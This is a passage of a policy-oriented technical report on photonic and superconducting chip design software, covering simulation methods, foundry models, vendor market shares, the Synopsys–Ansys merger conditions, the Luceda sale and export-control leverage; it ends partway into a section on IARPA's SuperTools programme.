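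Circuit simulation takes a list of components and their connections and predicts what comes out of the whole circuit. It replaces the millions of cells in each component with a small table of scattering parameters, or S-parameters. For example, s₂₁ is the wave leaving port 2 divided by the wave entering port 1, a complex number that gives the change in both strength and phase. In a component with two ports, the wave leaving port 1 is b₁ = s₁₁a₁ + s₁₂a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the waves going in and s₁₁ describes reflection. The wave leaving one component enters the next, so the simulator can combine the tables into one set of equations and solve it.

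One of the most common photonic circuits is the Mach-Zehnder interferometer. It splits light between two waveguides of different lengths and then recombines it. If the two waves arrive in step they add together, and if they arrive half a cycle apart they cancel. Ideally, the share of the light that gets through is:

T = cos²(π n ΔL/λ)

Here n is the effective index, ΔL the difference in length and λ the wavelength. Suppose the true index is 0.01 higher than the designer's simulation predicted, an error of about 0.4 percent for a typical silicon waveguide. With a path difference of 100 micrometres and a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, the phase difference between the two arms is off by 2π × 0.01 × 100/1.55, or about 4 radians, which is almost two-thirds of a full cycle. An interferometer designed to pass all the light would pass only about 20 percent of it.

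A waveguide a few nanometres too wide or too thick is enough to cause such an error. A more accurate solver would not have prevented it, because the solver would have calculated the right answer for the wrong dimensions. The choice of solver matters less. Liu and Poon's two programs put the ring's resonance at 1545.6 and 1545.0 nanometres, which corresponds to a difference in effective index of roughly 0.002. Part of that difference may come from how closely each program fits published data on silicon.

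Designers therefore need to know what a particular foundry actually produces. The foundry supplies this information as compact models, which are short mathematical descriptions of how each component behaves. It can build them from tables of measurements, fitted formulas or physical theory. Tables are simple but become impractical because each new variable, such as width, wavelength or temperature, multiplies the number of measurements needed.

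In *Process Variation-Aware Compact Model of Strip Waveguides for Photonic Circuit Simulation*, James, Rizzo and colleagues (2023) combined simulation with measurement. They used a commercial mode solver to find a 15-parameter formula for the effective index of waveguides 0.4 to 2.5 micrometres wide, then fitted it to measurements of dozens of different interferometers on a wafer from a commercial foundry.

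The measurements are hard to interpret because an interferometer lets the most light through at every wavelength where the phase difference is a whole number of cycles, and a peak looks the same whether that number is 150 or 151. In the example above, an index error of 0.0155 would shift the phase by one cycle and leave a peak at the same wavelength. James and colleagues therefore began with the spacing between peaks, which does not depend on the number of cycles. A rival foundry could learn to do the same, but it would have to make and measure the test wafers, and repeat the work whenever its process changed.

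Device simulators also help make these models. According to Ansys, whose Lumerical INTERCONNECT is a leading circuit simulator, a compact model typically combines measurements with detailed simulations of the component. Designers can keep using a finished model after losing access to the device simulator. The British company Wave Photonics (2026) supplies PDKs with S-parameters already calculated, so their users can go straight to circuit simulation. Restricting device simulators would therefore do the most harm to foundries preparing new PDKs and to companies that design their own components.

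Designers can also correct some errors after the chip is made. A small heater beside one arm of the interferometer changes its index and can supply the missing 4 radians, but it draws power constantly and each chip must be calibrated separately. *End-to-End Physical Design Automation Flow* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated manufacturing errors in a mesh of interferometers with 16 inputs. The ideal design passed 88 percent of the light, but with the errors it passed 12 percent. Correcting the factory's masks in advance restored the figure to 87 percent, though the light still came out of the wrong ports until the team also corrected the phases. Heaters could correct the phases without detailed knowledge of the factory, but the mask correction needed a good model of it.

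### Using an electrical simulator instead

Photonic chips almost always work with electronics. *Enabling data-driven and bidirectional model development in Verilog-A for photonic devices* (Azhigulov, Lu and colleagues, 2024) notes that electronic devices far outnumber photonic ones in any silicon photonic application. A designer who loses access to mainstream chip-design tools would therefore struggle to design the electronics, even with a full set of photonic tools.

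Designers want to simulate light and electronics together. They can run a photonic simulator and an electrical simulator side by side and pass data between them, but this may be slow when the circuit contains feedback. Alternatively, they can describe the photonic components in Verilog-A, a standard language for specifying how a component behaves in an electrical simulator, and then they don't need a photonic circuit simulator.

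Electrical simulators work with voltages and currents, and older Verilog-A models handled back-reflected light poorly. Azhigulov and colleagues solved this by using the voltage V and current I on a single wire to represent two light waves. The incoming wave is a = (V + RI)/(2√R) and the outgoing wave is b = (V − RI)/(2√R), where R is a fixed resistance. At each port, the model calculates the incoming wave from the voltage and current, multiplies it by S-parameters from a table of measurements, and sets the outgoing wave to the result.

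The researchers tested the method against manufactured circuits, including an optical cavity that lets light through at wavelengths near 1541 nanometres. A conventional Verilog-A simulation missed this transmission peak. Their method reproduced it, but they had first fitted their models to the measurements. The test therefore shows that the method can represent such a circuit, but doesn't show whether it can predict how a new one will behave. Two of the five researchers worked for Ansys Lumerical, which sells a simulator that the method could replace.

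Some components are harder to describe this way. According to *Compact Modeling and Rapid Simulation of Silicon Photonic Micro-Disk and Ring Modulators* (2023), models of ring modulators, which are built around a tiny resonator, lagged behind those of other components. The paper's model ran seven times faster than the best earlier ones and matched experiments more closely. Such gaps seem likely to close because researchers can publish a Verilog-A model for anyone with a compatible electrical simulator to use.

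### Drawing the layout

Layout software turns a circuit diagram and the components in a PDK into the file of shapes that goes to the foundry. Many photonic designers start with the layout and draw a circuit only when they want to simulate it. *Accelerating Photonic Integrated Circuit Design* explains that they can work this way because their chips have had only tens to a few hundred components. Zhou, Ma and Gu describe modern photonic chips with hundreds to thousands of components. A processor with billions of transistors has at least a million times as many parts as the larger of these photonic chips.

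Photonic designers need automation because each connection takes far more care than an electrical one. Most silicon photonic processes have only one layer for waveguides, so waveguides often have to cross, usually at right angles. A crossing can take up more than 10 × 10 micrometres. Bends generally need a radius of at least 5 micrometres, and the ports of connected components must face each other exactly. Moving one component can force a designer to redraw many of the waveguides around it.

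Designers often write scripts to do the repetitive work. A script is usually specific to one type of circuit and one foundry's PDK, but it works well for regular designs. The standard mesh for matrix arithmetic needs N(N − 1)/2 interferometers for N inputs, or 120 for 16 inputs and 2,016 for 64. A short program can draw either, because the pattern repeats. An irregular chip with 2,000 interferometers would take a huge amount of work to draw by hand.

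University researchers have made good progress on such chips. The 2026 design flow of Zhou, Yang and colleagues includes one program that places more than 1,000 components in about 100 seconds and another that routes more than 8,000 connections in 425 seconds. They describe the resulting layouts as nearly free of rule violations, so an engineer still has some repairs to make. Most earlier research tools produced only a plan that someone had to turn into a layout.

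Small designs need less automation, but that advantage is disappearing as chips grow. More important for a restriction, a university group with industry partners could build software for the largest of today's photonic chips. Much larger photonic chips could eventually need tools as finely tuned as the mainstream ones. In 2023, James and colleagues cited a projection of millions of components per chip within ten years.

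### Checking curved shapes

The last step checks the finished layout against the foundry's rules and lists any errors. Checking software was developed for electronic layouts, where edges run horizontally, vertically or at 45 degrees. Photonic layouts are full of curves, which the layout file stores as polygons with many short edges. Each corner has to move to the nearest point on a fine grid, so a waveguide that should be 500 nanometres wide might measure 499.4 nanometres at some points along a bend. If the foundry's minimum width is 500 nanometres, an ordinary checker reports an error at each of those points, although the waveguide is good.

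Design teams often spend weeks tracking down false errors of this kind, according to *Siemens Collaborates with GlobalFoundries to Provide Trusted Silicon Photonics Verification*, a press release published by I-Connect007. Siemens has an interest in stressing the problem because it sells a solution. Its checks use equations instead of fixed limits and can allow a small tolerance on curved edges. Siemens' *Design rule checking for silicon photonics* (2015) explains that the company first developed these checks for advanced electronic chips. Another company with a good electronic checker could probably adapt it in the same way.

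Other errors are real, because inverse design tends to produce irregular shapes with narrow gaps and thin necks that a factory cannot make reliably. According to *OptiClear* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a foundry may grant an exception, as AIM Photonics does, or reject the design, as GlobalFoundries and TSMC may. The software described in the paper repairs such shapes by removing thin features and filling narrow gaps. These operations can undo each other, because filling a gap may create a neck so thin that the next pass removes it. The software therefore looks for a shape that neither operation would change, and it reduced thousands of violations to zero within minutes. One of its two methods also tries to change the original as little as possible, since even a small alteration can spoil a component's performance.

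Checking a photonic layout against the intended circuit is also difficult. A designer who started from the layout may have no circuit diagram to compare it with. An electronic checker treats wires as perfect connections, whereas a photonic one must measure each waveguide's width, curvature and length along the curve. Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical verification for silicon photonics* gives the example of two overlapping waveguides, which can form a valid component with four ports. Two electrical wires that touched like that would short-circuit.

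### What customers and foundries said they need

In 2024 Synopsys, which then owned the RSoft device simulator, was planning to buy Ansys, the owner of Lumerical. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority asked customers, competitors and foundries how they would manage if one company owned both product lines, and reported their answers in *Anticipated Acquisition by Synopsys, Inc. of ANSYS, Inc* (2025).

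Device simulation caused the most concern. One customer was unsure how many other good tools existed for simulating photonic components. Another respondent thought the alternatives were not yet commercially viable, or depended on Lumerical to work with other software. Customers gave the authority no evidence that their in-house tools could serve as alternatives.

This seems to conflict with Liu and Poon's finding that a newer solver gives much the same results. But a company also pays for component libraries, technical support and links to its other software, and a rival may lack these even if it simulates the physics just as well. The authority was also considering whether customers could resist higher prices or poorer service, whereas a customer who had lost access completely would put up with a much less convenient tool.

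Circuit simulation looked easier to replace. Most customers said they needed it, and one competitor said Lumerical INTERCONNECT was used in virtually every design. But the Competition and Markets Authority found several other suppliers, and customers rated one of them, Photon Design, as strong. Most foundries considered Verilog-A models with an electrical simulator an alternative, and one expected use of these models to grow over the next five years because so many designers already have an electrical simulator. A customer that designs mixed electronic and photonic chips said it did not need a specialised photonic simulator. However, the electrical simulator that respondents named was Cadence's Spectre, so a designer who used it could come to depend on another American supplier.

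If the INTERCONNECT simulator stopped working with their layout software, about half of customers said they would change the layout software and the other half would change the simulator. Some had already written scripts to connect tools that the suppliers had never linked. Siemens sells layout software but has no photonic simulator of its own and relies on partners, including Lumerical, Optiwave and VPIphotonics, according to its *Photonic Design*.

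One chip-design customer preferred to use only foundry-certified tools for the final checks. Foundries cannot certify every tool, so established tools have an advantage that has little to do with how well competing tools work.

From hardest to easiest to replace, the four steps probably rank as follows:

1. Physical verification. A designer cannot simply switch to another checker, because the foundry decides which ones it trusts. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who uses a foreign foundry. A domestic foundry could rewrite its rules for a local checker, and device simulation would then be the hardest step to replace.
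2. Device simulation. The equations are public and competing solvers give similar results, but a company would need time to test a new solver and rebuild its library of components. Designers who use only a foundry's standard components would hardly notice the loss.
3. Layout. Hand drawing and scripts are enough for small or regular chips. Large irregular ones need automated tools, which universities are already developing.
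4. Circuit simulation. Several companies sell photonic simulators, and Verilog-A allows many designers to use an electrical one.

The foundry's measurements are harder to replace than any of this software. A designer with a good PDK can probably make a working chip even with mediocre tools, but without a PDK, even a designer with the best tools would first have to spend months making and measuring test chips. If a government restricted only the software, the foundry and every designer who already had the measurements would keep them.

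## Who owns the photonic design tools

A government can restrict photonic design software only through the companies that supply it, so those companies need to be few and subject to its laws or an ally's. In 2023 nearly all the leading suppliers were American or European. In the summer of 2025, Synopsys bought Ansys, which put the leading American simulation tools under one owner, and a Chinese company bought Luceda, the Belgian firm with the largest share of the layout software market.

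### Revenue shares in 2023

The best public figures come from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which estimated worldwide revenue shares when it reviewed the Synopsys deal. It published them as ranges to keep the companies' exact sales confidential.

| Type of tool | Supplier in 2023 | Home country | Share of 2023 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device simulation | Ansys and Synopsys together | United States | 60–70% |
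| Circuit simulation | Ansys | United States | 40–50% |
| Circuit simulation | VPIphotonics | Germany | 30–40% |
| Circuit simulation | Synopsys | United States | 10–20% |
| Circuit simulation | Photon Design | United Kingdom | 5–10% |
| Layout | Luceda | Belgium | 30–40% |
| Layout | Synopsys | United States | 20–30% |
| Layout | Cadence | United States | 20–30% |
| Layout | Siemens | Germany | 5–10% |
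| Layout | Latitude | China | 0–5% |

In device simulation, the smaller of the two merging companies, almost certainly Synopsys with RSoft, contributed 10 to 20 percentage points of the combined share. That would leave between 40 and 60 percent for Ansys' Lumerical. These are rough estimates that Ansys and Synopsys supplied themselves, without giving revenue for any rival.

The market for these tools also extends well beyond chips. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Orders To Aid Public Comment* (2025), a notice on the same merger, lists fibre-optic cables, laser ranging and solar panels among their other uses. Lumerical's share among designers of photonic chips could be well above or below its share of this wider market.

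Ansys and Synopsys told the British authority that they faced eight smaller rivals in device simulation, including Flexcompute, which makes Tidy3D, and the Swedish company COMSOL. None of the eight is based in China, even though Ansys and Synopsys had an incentive to make the list long, since more competition would have helped their case.

In circuit simulation, the two American companies together held 50 to 60 percent of the market. This estimate is probably too high, because the authority had no data for Luceda or the Canadian company Optiwave, and it left out electrical simulators running Verilog-A models. Higher revenue did not mean better customer ratings. Customers rated Lumerical INTERCONNECT strong or very strong, but they rated VPIphotonics, which had about a third of the market, only weak to average. One customer called Synopsys' OptSim "buggy, and difficult to integrate". Photon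 Design had good ratings but the smallest share of the four.

If the United States alone restricted circuit simulators, Chinese designers could turn to a German supplier with many existing users or a British one with a good reputation. The United States would need Germany and Britain to restrict them too.

American companies held a smaller share of the layout market than of the other two. Synopsys and Cadence together held 40 to 60 percent. The authority estimated that Luceda had the largest single share, although it thought its estimate of that share was slightly too high. Customers rated Luceda's software below the products of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

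These shares are all global, but a restriction would be aimed at China. The Competition and Markets Authority left open whether China belonged in the same market, because competition may work differently there. China's regulator found that the merging companies had a combined share of 65 to 70 percent in optical and photonic software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation announced investigation into Synopsys' acquisition*. That is close to the British regulator's figure for device simulation, but it may also be a global share.

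In Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's illustration, the target has enough of an alternative to resist at 85 percent, and even 70 percent is well below that. Western suppliers together may have passed 85 percent in device simulation in 2023, but only if the total includes companies in at least half a dozen countries.

### How hard it is to enter the market

Both authorities concluded that new competitors were unlikely to appear soon. The FTC found that developing such tools takes a lot of money, time and expertise, and that customers keep the same tools for a long time because switching is expensive. People in the industry told the Competition and Markets Authority that engineers who can develop specialised design software are extremely hard to find. The authority also doubted that a supplier could easily adapt a program written for one purpose to serve another.

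These findings are good evidence about ordinary competition, but a ban would change some of the conditions behind them. A competition authority asks whether a newcomer would win customers quickly enough to stop the established companies raising prices. A ban would remove those companies from the local market and leave all their customers there available to the newcomer. The difficulty of switching would no longer hold the newcomer back, because customers would have to switch anyway. The newcomer would still have to find the engineers and write the software, and the delay from a ban would depend mostly on how long that takes.

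### What Synopsys and Keysight own now

Synopsys acquired Lumerical when it completed its purchase of Ansys on 17 July 2025. Competition authorities had required Synopsys to agree to sell RSoft, its own device simulator, before the deal closed. The US FTC approved its final order by three votes to none.

The buyer was Keysight, a Californian maker of electronic test equipment and design software, which completed the purchase in October 2025. The FTC's terms bar Synopsys from buying the products back for ten years and require it to help Keysight hire the staff who work on them. The sale kept two competing American suppliers in the market. It made little difference to export control, because both companies have their headquarters in California and officials would only have to write to two companies instead of one.

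Synopsys almost certainly still owns OptSim, the circuit simulator, and OptoCompiler, the layout tool. The authorities' concerns did not extend to either product. The American order covered software for designing and simulating photonic devices. The Competition and Markets Authority examined circuit simulation and layout separately and found no competition problem in either. Keysight's list of what it bought includes the "RSoft photonic device tools" and four products for lenses and lighting, but not OptSim or OptoCompiler. Keysight had also recently launched its own circuit simulator, Photonic Designer.

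If so, one company now has tools for every main step of photonic design. Ansys had the best-regarded circuit simulator but no layout software, and Synopsys had good layout software but a weak circuit simulator. Going by the 2023 shares, an order to Synopsys alone would now affect 40 to 60 percent of device simulation, 50 to 60 percent of circuit simulation and 20 to 30 percent of layout. Before the merger, the United States would have had to restrict two companies to affect the same share.

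### China's conditions on the merger

China approved the merger on 14 July 2025, twelve days after the United States withdrew its letters restricting chip-design software. The deal was too small under Chinese rules to need approval, but the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's competition regulator, called it in and spent a year on it. Slaughter and May's *SAMR Issues Three Conditional Clearances after Year-long Hiatus*, a law firm's account, describes the result. China required the same sale of RSoft as the Western authorities, along with the sale of an Ansys program for analysing chips' power use. It then added conditions on Synopsys' behaviour that last at least ten years:

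- Synopsys must honour all existing customer contracts and keep supplying EDA products to Chinese customers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
- It may not make customers buy Synopsys and Ansys products together.
- It must keep supporting the standard file formats that the two companies' EDA products already support.
- It must maintain its existing interoperability agreements, which let its tools work with other companies' products, and renew them on request.
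- It must sign interoperability agreements with other EDA suppliers.

SAMR kept one further condition secret.

It is unclear which photonic tools the duty to supply covers. The duty concerns EDA products, and SAMR treated photonics software and EDA software as separate markets when it described the merger's possible harm, so Lumerical's device simulator could be excluded. INTERCONNECT is more likely to count as EDA software because it simulates circuits, and OptoCompiler is more likely still. The duty to honour existing contracts appears to be broader, so it may protect current Lumerical customers until their licences expire.

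A new American restriction could force Synopsys to break either American law or the supply condition China attached to its merger with Ansys. This would happen if the Bureau of Industry and Security barred it from supplying photonic tools to China and a Chinese customer with two years left on its contract then asked for a new licence key. An industry analyst, in Schnitger Corp's *China finally grants approval for Synopsys+Ansys* (2025), expected the condition to carry an implied "subject to US and Chinese law". That would be a sensible reading, but SAMR, the Chinese regulator, has not always been so accommodating.

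In 2020 China's market regulator, SAMR, approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, after Nvidia promised to supply Chinese customers fairly. American export controls later stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips in China. In December 2024 SAMR opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had broken its promises, according to the machine-written digest attached to Caixin Global's *China Approves Synopsys–Ansys Merger With Eight Conditions Amid Post-Sanctions Rebound* (2025).

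Synopsys would almost certainly obey a US restriction, as it did in May 2025, so the conditions are unlikely to keep the software available in China. But they do give China a legal reason to punish the company. Restricting only photonic tools would expose Synopsys' much larger Chinese business in mainstream EDA to retaliation for the sake of a very small market. These conditions do not bind Cadence or Siemens.

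Washington might also take a milder measure and let Synopsys keep selling to Chinese customers as long as they reported what they were designing. That could cause trouble too, because those customers could complain of discrimination if customers elsewhere did not have to do the same.

### The sale of Luceda

Luceda began in 2014 as a spin-off from research groups in Ghent and Brussels. Its main product, IPKISS, lets designers describe a photonic chip in Python, simulate it and produce the layout. On 12 August 2025 Luceda announced that it had a new owner, SMTX Technologies Singapore, a wholly owned subsidiary of Semitronix. Semitronix is a listed company in Hangzhou that sells software and test equipment for raising chip factories' yield, the share of their chips that work.

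The fullest account of Semitronix's purchase of Luceda is its stock-exchange notice, *关于全资子公司收购境外公司股权的公告* (2025), published under the company's Chinese name, 广立微. The price was €40 million, subject to adjustment for Luceda's debt and working capital on the day of the sale. Luceda had just made a small loss, and its revenue in the year to June 2025 was €4.2 million, so Semitronix paid about nine and a half times annual sales.

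Semitronix's board had approved the plan in July 2024 and kept it secret for more than a year. The board said it did this because politics strongly affected both companies' industries, and publicity might attract unnecessary attention and make government approval riskier. In its decision on Synopsys, published while the plan was still secret, the Competition and Markets Authority counted Luceda as a competitor that could win customers if Synopsys stopped its simulators from working with other companies' layout tools.

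Belgium had a chance to stop the sale. The contract required government approvals before completion and allowed extra time for a decision from the Interfederal Screening Commission, which reviews foreign investments in Belgium. Semitronix reported in August 2025 that the relevant authorities had approved the deal, and it mentioned no conditions. The two largest sellers, with 21 percent of the shares each, were Participatiemaatschappij Vlaanderen, the Flemish government's investment company, and Fidimec, an investment company linked to the Belgian chip research centre imec. Belgian public bodies apparently saw Luceda as an investment to sell at a good price and not as a strategic asset.

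Luceda is still headquartered in Belgium and says it operates independently. It opened a Shanghai office in 2021 and at the time described China as its second most important market, according to *China's Semitronix Group Acquires PIC Design Firm Luceda Photonics* (2025). Oaklins says Luceda's customers work in telecoms, data communications, sensing and quantum technology.

Western customers do not seem to have left in large numbers. *业绩符合预期，EDA 平台持续突破，硅光催化新机遇* (刘, 2026), a broker's note on Semitronix, puts Luceda's contribution to the group's 2025 revenue at €1.68 million. That covers the four and a half months after the sale and equals about €4.3 million a year, slightly more than before. Some customers may be waiting for their licences to end before leaving, so revenue could still fall.

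Western governments now have little leverage through Luceda. As a Belgian company, it must still follow Belgian and European law, and a government could in principle require a licence before it sent new versions to China. But its owner, Semitronix, can ask for the source code at any time, and a later rule could not bring back code that had already reached Hangzhou. Semitronix still depends on the people who wrote the software, and the contract required Luceda's key staff to sign amended employment terms before the sale went through. A restriction that stopped those engineers from working with Semitronix would slow the development of IPKISS, but Chinese customers could keep using the version they had.

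If the 2023 market shares still hold, the sale also raised Chinese companies' share of the layout market from at most 5 percent to between 30 and 45 percent. Western designers who use IPKISS now depend on a Chinese-owned supplier. This gives China little leverage over them, because customers already thought the American alternatives were better.

Luceda's revenue was €3.8 million in the year to June 2024, according to its accounts. If that was 30 to 40 percent of the world market for photonic layout software, the whole market was worth roughly €10 million to €13 million. It could be somewhat smaller, since Luceda's revenue includes training and other services. Semitronix spent 303 million yuan, about €37 million, on research in 2025, according to 刘. It also received about €3.5 million in government grants, nearly as much as Luceda's annual revenue. A medium-sized Chinese company can therefore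 spend more on research than the entire photonic layout market earns in revenue, whereas Chinese suppliers of mainstream EDA software have far less to spend than Synopsys.

Semitronix told its shareholders that photonic design software did not yet have the high barriers and near-monopoly of mainstream EDA. It was justifying a purchase, so it had reason to describe the opportunity generously. Even so, it chose to buy an established supplier instead of writing its own software, which fits the competition authorities' view that these tools take a long time to develop. The deal also shows that a foreign buyer can avoid that development time by paying €40 million, unless a government blocks the sale.

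What Semitronix can add to Luceda's software may matter more to China than the software itself. Semitronix already designs test chips for factories and measures the results across whole wafers. It plans to do the same for silicon photonics, with joint work on test chips, optical test equipment and software that makes designs easier to manufacture. This would help Chinese foundries with the measurements behind their process design kits, the hardest part of photonic design to replace. 刘 says the purchase also adds rule-checking tools. A Chinese foundry that worked with Semitronix on its measurements would have good reason to approve Semitronix's checker.

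### Tools developed in China

China had its own photonic design software companies before Semitronix bought Luceda. Latitude sells PIC Studio, a suite for simulating and laying out photonic circuits. Max-Optics and SimWorks sell device simulators that use finite-difference time-domain and related methods. Chinese products now cover all three types of tool, according to their vendors.

There is much less evidence about how good Max-Optics and SimWorks are. Liu and Poon's comparison covered only Lumerical and Tidy3D. A similar test of the two Chinese tools, ideally against manufactured chips, would most directly show whether Chinese designers could work without Lumerical. Given Flexcompute's success with Tidy3D, Chinese programmers could probably match Lumerical's results.

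Sales figures and regulators' findings suggest that the Chinese tools were still weak in 2023 and 2024. Latitude had at most 5 percent of layout revenue. Ansys and Synopsys told the Competition and Markets Authority that new Chinese suppliers with significant government funding were entering their markets, but the authority did not expect new entry to prevent the harm from the merger. SAMR also found, according to Slaughter and May, that the merger could harm competition in photonics software, so it evidently did not think Chinese suppliers could prevent that harm. SAMR may have had other motives, because the finding allowed it to impose conditions. Both regulators were also judging a market in which everyone could still buy Lumerical.

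Foundry support is probably a bigger obstacle than the physics. 广立微 told investors that leading foundries guard their silicon photonics technology closely, and that the shared production runs where smaller customers can test designs mostly use older processes. A Chinese tool supplier is therefore much more likely to get process data from a Chinese foundry than from TSMC or GlobalFoundries.

A new layout tool is more useful if it works with Lumerical, the leading simulator. China's merger conditions require Synopsys to sign interoperability agreements with other EDA suppliers. If Chinese companies qualify, which was presumably part of SAMR's aim, they can offer customers a connection to Lumerical until at least 2035. This would make their layout tools easier to sell and might also reduce demand for a Chinese device simulator.

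Luceda's IPKISS has its own circuit simulator, but for device simulation 广立微 lists connections to Lumerical, Tidy3D and Simulia, a product of the French company Dassault Systèmes. A designer who draws a chip in Chinese-owned software is therefore still likely to use an American or French program to simulate a new component in detail.

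## Superconducting logic: the design tools and who can use them

Very few companies sell design software for superconducting logic. For decades research groups wrote their own programs and laid out most circuits by hand. The best tools today exist largely because an American intelligence agency began funding them in 2017. The teams it funded included universities in South Africa, Japan and France. Some of the resulting programs are open source, so it is too late to restrict them.

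### How a pulse represents a bit

Current can cross a Josephson junction without any voltage as long as it stays below a limit, the critical current, which is around 0.1 milliamps in many of these circuits. If the current briefly exceeds the limit, the junction emits a short voltage pulse and settles down again. During the pulse, the quantum phase on one side of the junction turns through a full circle relative to the other side. The voltage at any moment depends on how fast the phase is turning:

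V = (Φ₀/2π) × (dφ/dt)

Here φ is the phase difference and Φ₀ is the flux quantum. Magnetic flux in a superconducting loop comes only in whole multiples of Φ₀. When the phase advances by one full turn, 2π, the voltage added up over time always equals Φ₀. *Latest development on superconductive sensors, detectors and their applications at SIMIT* (Xie, 2024) gives Φ₀ as 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ volt-seconds, or 2.07 millivolt-picoseconds. A pulse that lasts 2 picoseconds therefore averages about 1 millivolt. A faster junction produces a taller, narrower pulse with the same area.

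The energy of one switching event is roughly the critical current multiplied by the flux quantum. At a critical current of 0.1 milliamps, that is 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, close to the figure of about 10⁻¹⁹ joules from IEEE TCCA, an engineering society's committee on computer architecture.

In single flux quantum (SFQ) logic, the absence of a pulse means 0, so without a timing signal, a 0 looks the same as a 1 that has not arrived yet. Most SFQ gates therefore produce an output only when a clock pulse arrives. An AND gate, for example, then emits a pulse only if both inputs have received one since the previous clock pulse. Until the clock pulse arrives, the gate stores any input pulse as a flux quantum in a small superconducting loop.

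### Keeping signals in step

In an ordinary chip, a signal can pass through many gates in one clock tick. In SFQ logic, each clocked gate takes a whole tick, which changes what design software has to do.

Suppose a gate at level 4 of a circuit has two inputs, one from a gate at level 3 and the other straight from the circuit's input. The first signal has passed through three clocked gates, so it arrives three ticks after it entered the circuit. The level 4 gate would then combine it with data that entered three ticks later. To prevent this, the designer has to put three storage cells on the direct path, each of which holds the signal for one tick. Engineers call this path balancing.

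In *An Integrated Approach towards VLSI Implementation of SFQ Logic*, Meher, Çelik and colleagues (2024) found that storage cells accounted for about half of all the junctions in their designs. Most of the researchers worked for Hypres, an American superconducting-electronics company that had partnered with Synopsys. To save junctions, they added a second, slower clock and a cell that holds a value and delivers it again on each tick of the fast clock. One such cell can replace the three in the example.

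The extra clock cut the number of junctions in a small multiplying circuit from 87,360 to 29,283, but it also lowered the circuit's top clock speed from 5.8 to 3.3 gigahertz. In a much larger version, it cut the number from 4.6 million to 1.2 million with no loss of speed, because long wires already limited the circuit to 0.45 gigahertz.

Software must also account for each pulse being able to drive only one gate. Sending a signal to two places takes a splitter, which contains junctions of its own. The clock has to reach nearly every gate, so it needs a very large tree of splitters. Synopsys laid out a 4-bit processor, copied from a 1970s AMD part, that used 16,840 gates, according to Holmes (2022) in *Superconductor Electronic Design Tools for Qubit Control*.

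### Inductance and trapped magnetic flux

A superconducting loop stores a 1 as a current that circulates without fading. The size of the current is the flux quantum divided by the loop's inductance, which measures how much magnetic flux a given current produces. A loop with an inductance of 10 picohenries carries about 0.21 milliamps. If the finished loop has 12 picohenries instead, the current drops to 0.17 milliamps, which may be too little to switch the next junction.

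Designers therefore need to calculate inductance from the shapes in the layout, a step known as extraction. Extraction tools for ordinary chips focus on resistance and capacitance. Tools for superconducting circuits have to include the inductance that comes from the electrons' motion and the effect of each wire's current on its neighbours. According to *Recent Progress in Design Automation of Superconductor Circuits* (Schindler and Fourie, 2026), some electromagnetic simulators treat a superconductor as a perfect conductor and leave out the electrons' contribution.

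The calculation is slow. In an example from Holmes, extracting a model of a ring of seven cells, about 0.2 millimetres on a side, took 58 minutes and 15.8 gigabytes of memory. The ring had 174 components, or 3,007 counting the magnetic links between them. At that rate nobody could extract a chip with a million junctions in one piece, so designers extract each standard cell once and build the chip from copies.

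Cells also need wide tolerances. Meher and colleagues aimed for cells that still worked with inductances 40 percent too high or too low, supply currents 30 percent off and critical currents 20 percent off. Their storage cell missed the supply current target because it failed once that current was about 19 percent too low.

Magnetic fields can stop even a well-designed circuit from working. Niobium, the usual metal, becomes superconducting at about 9.2 kelvin and pushes out most of the magnetic field as it cools, but some can stay trapped in the metal as whole flux quanta. The current circling each trapped quantum can make nearby junctions switch too easily or not at all until someone warms the chip and cools it again. A field of 1 microtesla, about a fiftieth of the Earth's, sends around 480 flux quanta through every square millimetre.

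Engineers shield the chip and cut slots in the metal where flux can settle harmlessly, but they also need software to predict the effects of any flux that remains. Schindler and Fourie report that their simulations of trapped flux matched measured jumps in the critical current of a simple two-junction device. They also say that only two circuit simulators, JoSIM and PSCAN, correctly model how trapped flux affects a circuit. Their company develops JoSIM, so they have an interest in this claim, but ordinary chip tools have no need for this feature.

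### Adiabatic logic and qubits

Adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron (AQFP) logic also runs on Josephson junctions at about 4 kelvin, but its gates switch gradually and lose even less energy than SFQ gates. Alternating currents both power and clock the gates. *SuperFlow* (Xie, Dong and colleagues, 2024) estimates that AQFP logic could be 10,000 to 100,000 times as energy-efficient as the best transistors, with a clock of several gigahertz. SFQ circuits can run faster, at tens of gigahertz.

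An AQFP designer has to balance paths too, and must follow some extra rules. For example, if a wire between two rows of gates is too long, the software must insert a whole extra row of cells to relay the signals. In AQFP, a gate that outputs the majority of three inputs also uses no more junctions than a two-input AND gate, so good software rewrites the logic to use majority gates.

SuperFlow does all of this without a commercial tool. It starts from two free programs for ordinary chips, Yosys for synthesis and DREAMPlace for placement, and adds the AQFP rules. On average, its layouts needed 12.8 percent less wire than those of earlier AQFP placement tools. A university team can therefore do much of the design work by modifying public software.

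Designing the qubits of a superconducting quantum computer requires careful electromagnetic simulation and little logic synthesis. A qubit chip has at most a few hundred or a few thousand main components, but each must resonate at a precise frequency and interact with its neighbours by the right amount. IBM's Qiskit Metal, an open-source program, draws qubit layouts and passes them to a simulator such as Ansys HFSS. Keysight sells a commercial package, and Amazon has published Palace, an open-source electromagnetic solver.

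Engineers cannot design an SFQ processor with any of these qubit tools. The tools matter here mainly because qubits now attract much of the effort. Schindler and Fourie describe a strong shift from superconducting computing towards quantum applications, and say that they now develop their own tools around what qubit designers ask for.

### The SuperTools programme

In 2013 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a programme to build SFQ processors and memory. The programme exposed how poor the design tools were. Existing software could synthesise, check and lay out circuits of only about 10,000 junctions, or 1,000 gates. Many groups had written their own programs in incompatible formats. Razmkhah and Febvre complained about this in *JOINUS* (2019), which introduced a free interface for two of the simulators.

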